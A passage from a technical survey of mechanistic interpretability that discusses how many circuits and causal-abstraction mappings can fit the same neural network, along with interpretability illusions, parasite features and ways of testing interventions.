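| Predicted output after the swap | 1 and 0 = 0 | 1 or 0 = 1 |

If the network outputs 0 after the swap, the second interpreter's prediction is wrong. Four inputs give 16 base–source pairs. If the network works by the first formula and this neuron holds "not (A and B)", the first interpreter's claim has an IIA of 1, while the second interpreter's predictions are right for 10 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.625.

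But the second interpreter can still look for "A and not B" in another neuron. IIA scores an algorithm together with a location, so a low score counts only against that combination. A perfect score doesn't rule out other algorithms either, because one of them might score just as well somewhere else in the same network.

### The count

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly. They tested every circuit in it and found 85 with zero error. They then listed the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 per circuit on average and 45,543 in total. They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network, but tested only two formulas for XOR. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and together they had 159 minimal perfect mappings, meaning perfect mappings that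 no other perfect mapping contained.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

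Harder training reduced the ambiguity a little. When a network had to compute several gates at once, the counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, but didn't change significantly after that. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the remaining circuits had so many more interpretations that the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

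The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each and a single output, using the activations that real images produced. They found 3,209 valid circuits. If the rest of the network contains any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 could complete it, so the whole network has at least that many. This shows that the problem isn't limited to logic gates, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network.

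### Which explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but either propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is reasonable, but it counts some pairs that hardly disagree as incompatible. Their appendix describes a second XOR network in enough detail to see how this happens.

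They tested 56 formulas on that network, and four had perfect mappings. The first two were "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]". The second uses the same two neurons as the first but swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 in each, so both formulas predict the same result for every interchange intervention. The other two compute XOR in the same way, then combine the answer with "A or B", which leaves it unchanged. All four formulas therefore use the same basic algorithm.

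Other differences come from describing neurons as if they had only two values. For one circuit in this network, the appendix lists 24 interpretations. Half of them read the first neuron as "not both inputs are on" and the second as "neither input is on", while the other half reverse the labels. The labels depend on the listed thresholds. Each neuron's activation falls into one of three ranges, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are on. A threshold between the ranges for one and two inputs gives the label "not both", and a threshold between those for zero and one gives "neither". If variables could have three values, an interpreter could say that both neurons track how many inputs are on, and both sets of labels would be coarser descriptions of this. The labels would still conflict if they were claims about which distinction the next layer uses. An experimenter could test such a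 claim by moving only the first neuron from its "one input on" range to its "two inputs on" range. If the neuron matters only as a signal for "neither", the output shouldn't change.

Some of the 24 interpretations give the same output on every real input. For example, one neuron in the next layer could be read as "not both, or neither" or simply as "not both". These are equivalent because "neither" is already a case of "not both". The earlier example with x₁ and x₂ was similarly ambiguous, but a new input could resolve that ambiguity.

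Overlapping circuits also inflate the count. If adding a connection to a perfect circuit doesn't change its answers, the versions with and without that connection count as two circuits.

A more serious disagreement remains about location. In the second XOR network, "A or B" could be in either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer. Both neurons may carry it, with each pathway sufficient on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and distinguishes it from underspecification, where many models fit because the data are too limited. It recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination and a narrower range of permitted explanations for underspecification. If neither works, researchers should report all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

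The count of 45,543 interpretations therefore overstates how many different things the first network might be doing. But the search missed some possibilities, because it assigned each logic gate to a single neuron and ignored gates spread across several.

### Would the smallest circuit win?

Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

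"Smallest" can also mean more than one thing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four kinds of minimal circuit and shows that they can all differ in one toy network. The network has six components and outputs the XOR of all of them (1 if an odd number are 1). The first component is x₂, the second and third are both x₁, the fourth and fifth are both x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

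| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

A common way to find a circuit is to remove components one at a time until removing any remaining one would change the output. Here, that procedure removes component 6 and stops at components 1 to 5. Yet removing 2 and 3 together would leave a working circuit.

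In this network, only component 1 meets the strictest definition. But it is hard to say that the network computes its answer with component 1 rather than with components 2 and 4, because in either case the remaining components cancel to 0. The smaller circuit gives a shorter description, but nothing in the network's behaviour shows that it is the real one. Size also doesn't always decide between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two equally small explanations that a symmetry of the model maps onto each other.

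### Circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for two that differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in GPT-2 for a standard test called indirect object identification. Given a sentence that first mentions John and Mary and then ends with "John gave the drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. The researchers searched for a sparse set of connections that could perform this task with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

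The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every example right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. On eight other tests, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many mechanisms, none of them privileged. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, accurate circuits with little overlap should exist. Each connection adds a small vector to the result, and there are so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. But a circuit that works because its vectors happen to add up to the right total is a poor candidate for a mechanism, so the proof is also a reason to doubt that accuracy is enough to identify a mechanism.

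Their results also show signs of a shared core. GPT-2 has roughly 32,500 connections in their analysis, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, half as many as the two circuits actually shared. The overlap exceeded chance by much more in a series of 20 searches, in which each circuit used about 3% of the connections. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 circuits, whereas random selection would almost certainly have produced none. Those 11 alone were over 90% accurate.

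Within this core, the team found three connections that were 86.7% accurate by themselves. They form a chain from the input, through an early layer and one late attention head, to the output. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so Chen and colleagues say none of them is indispensable. But deleting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When the team excluded all three and searched again, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task.

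Separate searches on sentences with each order of the names did find accurate circuits without the three connections. This suggests that the three matter partly because they work for both orders. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure assumes the model handles all the examples in the same way. Researchers average each connection's importance over all the examples and get one circuit, without checking that assumption.

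The accuracy test is also lenient, since a circuit only has to rank one name above the other. In the three-connection chain, the attention head has no input that would direct its attention to particular words, so it presumably attends to every word equally. If the head lowers the score of each name it attends to, it will lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. Such a circuit could do well on this test without identifying the indirect object.

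Circuits are more alike when they have to pass a stricter test. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to make the right choice and 34% when they had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from using a weak test, but circuits that pass the stricter one can still differ substantially.

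### Testing whether two circuits do the same thing

Counting shared connections can't show whether two circuits work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared what circuits do as well as what they contain. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

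Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 76% on average in the smallest model and by only 37% in the largest. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so most of the variation did not come from word frequency. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

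To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in just one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the connections came from and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred. In every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common connections and the full circuits. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, at least 94% of the benefit transferred.

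To check that their test could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case in which the mechanisms differ. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first symbol. Six of the networks used separate components for the two rules, which the researchers confirmed by disabling each group. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

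These results are good evidence that the models don't have separate copying mechanisms for rare and common words. They are weaker evidence that every circuit implements "one mechanism", because if a model had two independent routes that both worked for all words, circuits for either route would also transfer perfectly. Chen's two circuits, for example, are both fully accurate on the same sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with several routes in one model, and that researchers would have to disable several circuits in a targeted way to test for them.

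Their interchange interventions don't settle this either. They replaced a model's internal state for words from one band with its state for words from another, and the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time in every model but the smallest. But they made this comparison at the layer where swapping worked best, the last layer in three of the five models. By the last layer, the state probably contains the answer, and two different computations could have produced it.

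How researchers run a circuit also affects the comparison. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected. This raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 0.22 to 0.85. An incomplete circuit can then look nearly perfect because the extra connections let it use other parts of the network.

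### Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tries to determine whether two whole networks have equivalent interpretations without specifying either network's algorithm. Since many circuits can implement one interpretation, it compares families of implementations instead of single circuits. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

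The test first makes altered copies of each network. The changes affect only components outside the circuit for the task, so they shouldn't change how the network does the task. The test then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own altered copy or the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If the networks share an interpretation, the altered copy should be closer only about half the time, which gives a "congruity" score of 1. If the altered copy is always closer, the score is 0.

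The paper checks the test on networks whose algorithms are known. Each network determines whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity, measured with 100 networks per algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms.

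For the task with John and Mary, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. These scores fit the earlier findings, but models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Two of the Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with a GPT-2 model, and the paper doesn't explain why.

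A more basic difficulty with using the test on large models is that researchers have to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can make altered copies. If GPT-2 has several circuits for this task, as Chen and colleagues found, a component outside one circuit may belong to another, and changing it could change how the model works.

Whether two networks share an interpretation also depends on how much detail the interpretation includes. All networks that give the same answers share an interpretation that specifies only the input and the output, but hardly any two share one that specifies every activation. Sorting a list in ascending order and sorting it in descending order are different algorithms if the description includes the order, but the same algorithm if the description is only "sort the list, then check it". An interpreter therefore has to choose the level of detail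 before asking whether two accounts conflict.

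## Can interventions rule out false interpretations?

An interpreter can test an account of a network, however detailed, by changing the network's internal state and predicting what the network will do next. Successful predictions of this kind are better evidence than successful predictions on ordinary inputs, because an intervention can separate things that always occur together in the data. Suppose a language model has one internal variable for whether a film review is negative and another for whether it is long, and in the data all the negative reviews are long and all the others are short. Both variables then predict the model's output equally well. An experimenter can change one variable while holding the other fixed and see whether the output changes, even though no review in the data would produce that combination. This is the step from association to intervention on Pearl's ladder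 of causation.

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. An early answer required only some mapping under which changes in the system's state follow the program's steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too lenient. A clock, for example, is in a different state every second, so anyone can label its states with the successive steps of a chess program and conclude that the clock is playing chess. David Chalmers replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match the program's. The clock fails this requirement because nobody can move a single "piece" in it and get the program's reply. Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to make the requirement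 precise.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that sets its value from the values of others. Algorithms and neural networks both fit this description. To intervene is to override a rule, for instance by holding a variable at a chosen value. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a matching translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that

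τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. It makes no difference whether the experimenter intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. It checks whether x₁ = x₂ (B₁) and whether x₃ = x₄ (B₂), then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In the network, two hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and two more do the same for x₃ and x₄. The first two neurons have equal activations only when x₁ = x₂, so together they can represent B₁.

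In one example, the base input is (1,1,0,1) and the source is (1,0,0,0). On the base, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. If the algorithm receives B₁ from the source, neither pair counts as matching and the output becomes 1. In the network, the four neurons are (0,0,0,1) on the base, and the first two are (1,0) on the source. Replacing the first two base values with those from the source gives (1,0,0,1), which the later layers turn into the output that stands for 1, as the algorithm predicts.

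Each variable in this example has its own neurons, an arrangement that researchers call constructive abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that without this requirement, exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

In most networks, though, a single neuron helps represent many things. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the activations h into new coordinates z = φ(h), and look for the algorithm's variables among those coordinates. The kind of map they choose reflects what they assume about how networks store information. If they leave h unchanged, they assume that variables correspond to neurons. If they use a rotation, they assume that variables correspond to directions or flat subspaces, while a non-linear map allows variables to be stored in almost any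 way.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard way to find such a map. DAS uses gradient descent, whereas earlier methods tried combinations of neurons by brute force.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, and a layer of the network that might hold it. She reserves k of the new coordinates for the variable and leaves the others for everything else.
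2. She picks a base input and a source input, and works out what the algorithm would output on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. She runs the network on both inputs and translates both sets of activations with φ. She copies the k reserved coordinates from the source into the base, translates back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish.
4. Gradient descent adjusts φ to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
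5. After training on many pairs, she measures interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

If φ is a rotation and k is 1, the third step moves the base along a single direction v of length one:

h_new = h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·v] v.

The researcher has to guess k or try several values, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

The first experiments with DAS found perfect alignments for variables that encode whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. But the entailment representation could be broken down into smaller representations of which words were present, while the equality representation couldn't. A perfect score therefore didn't establish whether the network represented entailment itself.

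IIA is also a form of predictive success, since it measures how well an account predicts the network's responses to interventions. Training has adjusted part of that account, the map, to make those predictions correct. As with any prediction, a high score supports the account only if false accounts would probably have scored lower. Méloux and colleagues had already found many perfect alignments in tiny networks without training any maps.

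### A map from any network to any algorithm

If φ can be any invertible function, false accounts don't score lower. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
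- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, and they prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second. The theorem covers interventions that take their values from runs on possible inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

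The proof constructs φ like a lookup table. Suppose inputs a and b put a layer in different states, and φ assigns those states the coordinates (1,1) and (2,2). Either coordinate alone identifies the input and therefore determines the value of every variable in any algorithm. Copying the first coordinate of b into a gives (2,1), which belongs to no input. We can therefore choose the inverse map so that it sends (2,1) to a state from which the network produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Every swap can get a different state because there are only countably many swaps but a continuum of states.

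Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples, but in experiments they often learned maps that worked just as well on new examples.

Sutter and colleagues first revisited a small network from the original work on DAS, which receives four vectors and decides whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" is the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?". With rotations as maps, IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network keeps them. With reversible neural networks as maps, the drop disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80% even when the network being interpreted had random weights. IIA for one algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with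 every kind of map. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small to recover it.

They then turned to indirect object identification, a task in which a model must work out whether John or Mary receives the drink. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task, while those with 160 million and 410 million do. Randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached 100% IIA with non-linear maps. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these randomly initialised models, and the evidence for them is purely experimental.

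The largest model became able to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers achieved nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint from the beginning. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that rotations reveal what the model has learned, though they find that conclusion tempting. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

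This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss features that the network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that such features exist. If they allow complex maps, they may learn nothing about the network from a high score, and they have no principled limit on how complex the maps can be. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, where control tasks helped expose overly flexible probes but never settled how complex a probe should be.

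A further experiment partly solves this problem. In the main tests, the new sentences contained names that the map had already seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model with entirely new names, the non-linear map failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Perhaps the map had memorised how to make the random network produce particular names. New sentences with familiar names hadn't exposed this failure, so a test's inputs have to be new in a respect that matters to the claim.

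### The dispute over dormant pathways

Rotations raise a separate problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) argues that an intervention along a direction can produce the expected output through a route the network doesn't normally use. The paper's toy network has three hidden neurons and copies its input x to its output.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight in the output |
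|---|---|---|
| First | x | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 |
| Third | x | 1 |

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, with activations (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). An intervention along v = (1,1,0)/√2 changes the base activations to (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as a copying algorithm predicts. The same holds for any other pair of inputs, so the direction has perfect IIA even though it leaves out the neuron that does the copying. The intervention uses variation in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

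Their criterion of faithfulness uses the null space of the next layer's weights, which is the set of changes to the activations that don't affect that layer's result. They split v into a part in the null space and a remainder. Ordinary variation in the null space can't affect the output, so if v is faithful, they expect the remainder alone to work about as well as v. If the remainder has a much smaller effect than v, they call v illusory.

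Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test rejects the right answer in the toy network, the direction (0,0,1), which is the third neuron alone. Its null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Intervening along the whole direction gives 5, but intervening along the remainder gives only 1.8. The suspicious direction (1,1,0)/√2 does better, since its remainder gives 2.6.

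These numbers depend on how the remainder is scaled, however. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code stretches the remainder to length one, and expect this to make the discrepancy worse. In this network it has the opposite effect, because an intervention along the stretched remainder gives exactly 5 for both directions, so the test accepts both. The null-space test fails to pick out the third neuron whichever way the experimenter scales the remainder.

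Wu and colleagues' own criterion is IIA. If the score is 100%, they regard the algorithm as a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. The lower the score, the less confidence they have in the explanation. They consider the result in the toy example a fact about the geometry of its representations, not an illusion. A network that computes x − x + x can be described as copying its input in two different ways, and they think interpreters should be able to discover both.

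Wu and colleagues also doubt that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in a real model. GPT-2 gets indirect object identification right 91.6% of the time, but the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in its multi-layer perceptrons (a component of every layer) had an IIA between 0.0% and 4.2%. Makelov and colleagues used a different measure, the fractional change in the gap between the scores of the two names. Wu and colleagues take an IIA of 4% as a sign that the search found nothing. In their own work on Alpaca, another language model, IIA was around 85% even in demanding tests on unfamiliar inputs.

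This is a good objection to the GPT-2 evidence, but it doesn't refute the toy example, where the suspicious direction has a perfect IIA. An interpreter also can't dismiss a direction merely because intervening on it creates a state that no input produces, since changing only the third neuron also creates such a state, (1,0,5).

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) draws a more useful distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence from a network's ordinary states. The state (1,0,5) differs from the ordinary state (5,0,5) only in the first neuron, which has no effect, so the divergence is harmless. The divergence in (3,2,1) is pernicious because the result comes from a neuron that is never active in normal use. Someone who wants to know how the network copies its input has good reason to accept the first intervention and reject the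 second.

### Parasite features

An intervention can mislead even without a dormant pathway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alignment map can combine two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. The first is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs with some property from inputs without it. The second is a steering direction, along which a large enough push changes the output predictably. If a map links them, swapping the property between inputs changes the output as though the network had used the property to choose its output.

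In one thought experiment, a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects in number, and an added neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. But a map can use a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the number of the verb. Swapping values along that direction makes the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

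With a general linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

h_new = h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·r] w.

The map reads the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along w. If the map is a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, but an invertible linear map requires only that r·w = 1, so it can read gender along r and write verb number along w.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of a state lies between −1.5 and −1 for masculine subjects and between 1 and 1.5 for feminine ones. A second coordinate above 1 makes the verb plural, and one below −1 makes it singular. All the subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is −2 for every sentence. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.8). If the base is (−1, −2) and the source is (1, −2), they differ by 2 along r, so the swap adds 2w = (2, 3.6). This gives (1, 1.6), and the verb becomes plural. Two feminine subjects differ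 by at most 0.5 along r, so a swap between them raises the second coordinate to at most −1.1 and the verb stays singular.

The theorem in *Parasite Features* states when such a map exists. There must be a discriminative direction that separates the two groups by more than δ_disc on each side of zero, and a steering direction, not parallel to it, that controls the output beyond ±δ_steer. The states must also satisfy

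gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

"Gap" is the smallest distance between any ordinary state and a steering threshold, "spread" is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction, and "max" is the largest ordinary value along the steering direction. In the example, the left side is 1/0.5 = 2 and the right side is about (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. When the inequality holds, a push can be strong enough to change the output between groups but too weak to change it within one.

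The proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers without intervention, a condition the theorem doesn't state. Otherwise, a swap within a group preserves the wrong answer. A model that adds correctly meets this condition for an addition algorithm. An English model doesn't meet it for an algorithm that gives women plural verbs, so in that case the theorem explains how a swap can change the verb but doesn't establish full causal abstraction.

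Sutter and colleagues looked for this gender-to-verb feature in Pythia 1B, using sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The feature is a useful control because the number of an English verb doesn't depend on its subject's gender. Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they rotated the whole state, applied a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates, and swapped one of those two. These maps made the subject's gender determine the verb's number across many layers, on sentences not used in training. Rotations had weaker and less consistent effects.

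### The carry in two-digit addition

The second main task involves a feature that researchers might well expect to find. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it could compute a carry from 7 + 4 and use it to raise the tens digit. If it does, replacing this carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had tried rotations and failed to align a carry variable with Llama. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded, and this result could easily have been mistaken for the discovery of a carry feature.

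Sutter and colleagues examined layer 20, where the map worked best. They moved states to points across the plane formed by the map's two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal of the plane. Moving states along the perpendicular diagonal raised or lowered the answer by ten, but only past a threshold in each direction. Both groups of ordinary states lay between these thresholds, where the answer didn't change.

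The same procedure gave a different result for a faithful feature, Pythia's link between a subject's number and its verb's number. Pythia's ordinary states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and the two directions could coincide.

The right angle is the weaker part of this diagnosis, because a linear map can change angles. Stretching the plane could make the two diagonals meet at 60° without changing anything in Llama, but no linear map can change which side of a threshold a state is on. If an experimenter replaces both coordinates of a sum without a carry with those of a sum with a carry, the answer generally stays the same. It changes only when she swaps just the coordinate that the map constructed, which moves the state to a part of the plane where neither kind of sum normally lies. This is good evidence that Llama doesn't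 obtain the carry from ordinary variation in this plane alone, though the plane could still matter in combination with other directions.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether Llama needs the plane. They removed those two dimensions from the activations and let the model continue.

| Intervention at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the plane found by the map | 98.8% |
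| Remove a random plane (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that had lost its only carry signal should make many mistakes. The loss of 0.3 percentage points is tiny by comparison, but it is larger than the typical variation between random planes, so the plane may contribute a little.

Removal can also miss a component that the model normally uses, if later layers compensate for its loss. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and call the small drop strong evidence rather than proof. Their other results make compensation a less plausible explanation. They trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 because of a carry. Since maps for these false features are so easy to find,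 a successful map for a change of 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses that feature.

Despite these results, Llama might have a carry variable in a different layer, or in a form that linear maps can't recover.

Parasite features are closely related to the dispute over dormant pathways. Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features, in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output. More generally, a parasite's discriminative direction may serve some other purpose, and its steering direction may be active on other inputs. The intervention can therefore produce a state that the model reaches naturally from different sentences, so a search for unusual internal states may not detect the problem.

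In their discussion of alignment, Geiger and colleagues describe a small system with the same structure. It stores the answer to the first equality question in D₁ and the final answer in D₂, and outputs D₂. Nothing later depends on D₁. Yet an invertible translation turns the system into the algorithm with B₁ and B₂: let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. To change B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed, the experimenter must change both D₁ and D₂, and only the change in D₂ affects the output. The translation is mathematically exact, but whether the system "really" uses B₁ depends on which translations an interpreter accepts. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax standards may produce too many claims about representation.

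### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour, while its role is the operation it performs in the computation. The steering direction in Pythia is causally relevant to the verb's number, but its role isn't to pass on the subject's gender.

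The effect of an intervention can misrepresent what a component contributes. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song soon recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region's activity, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. In language models, removing an attention head can instead understate its contribution, because later components may compensate for the loss to a degree that varies from input to input.

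Defenders of causal abstraction can respond to the false positives by restricting the maps, for example to rotations. Rotations didn't find the carry feature in Llama, and they can't strengthen a weak signal as other linear maps can. But a second theorem in *Parasite Features* shows that rotations can also produce parasites if the two groups of inputs are much further apart along the discriminative direction. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations moved the verb in the gender task as strongly as the more flexible maps did, with best scores of 2.53 and 2.46 on a logarithmic scale. Sutter and colleagues don't know whether those rotations had found parasites. Restricting the maps also excludes any features that the network stores non-linearly, so an interpreter needs independent reason to think that the restriction suits the network.

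A second safeguard is to test the map on unseen inputs, which fits Geiger and colleagues' view that implementation is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The test with new names exposed the map for the random Pythia network. It wouldn't expose every parasite, because a discriminative direction can also generalise. In another task from *Parasite Features*, a map made Llama's verdict on a review depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food, instead of on the adjectives. The map still worked with subjects and adjectives that weren't in the training set, and on average made the intended verdict 37 times more probable relative to the alternative. A harder test would change the relationship between the property and the output as well as the vocabulary, for instance by including sentences for which the proposed feature and the established mechanism predict different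 verdicts.

Interpreters can also remove a feature to test whether a behaviour depends on it, since a successful swap shows only that changing the feature can produce the behaviour. If removal has little effect, experimenters can check for compensation by disabling the suspected backup at the same time. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on mice preparing to move after a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, it didn't recover before the delay ended. Both results were needed to indicate that each half could maintain the plan and restore the other. For Llama, the equivalent would be to remove the plane in layer 20 together with any other place from which the carry can be read.

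Hu and colleagues mainly recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same. If a direction in Llama holds the carry, altering it should change the tens digit but not the ones digit. But a parasite that adds ten would usually pass that test. A stricter prediction concerns the components that combine the carry with the tens digits. Altering the direction should change their activity in the same way as replacing 27 + 62 with 27 + 64, which creates a carry through the input. A parasite enters the computation through the steering direction and might bypass those components.

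To make this prediction, an interpreter has to identify the later components and say what they do. Those claims usually rest on further probes or alignment maps, which could also be wrong. Still, it is harder for a false account to match several such measurements than to get the final answer right, as long as the researcher doesn't train all the maps to agree.

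## How rival accounts of the same small networks were tested

When a network has only one hidden layer, an interpreter can compare an account of it with every weight. Several teams have done this for the same kind of network, trained to combine permutations. Each team found evidence for an account that the next team rejected or revised.

### Multiplying permutations

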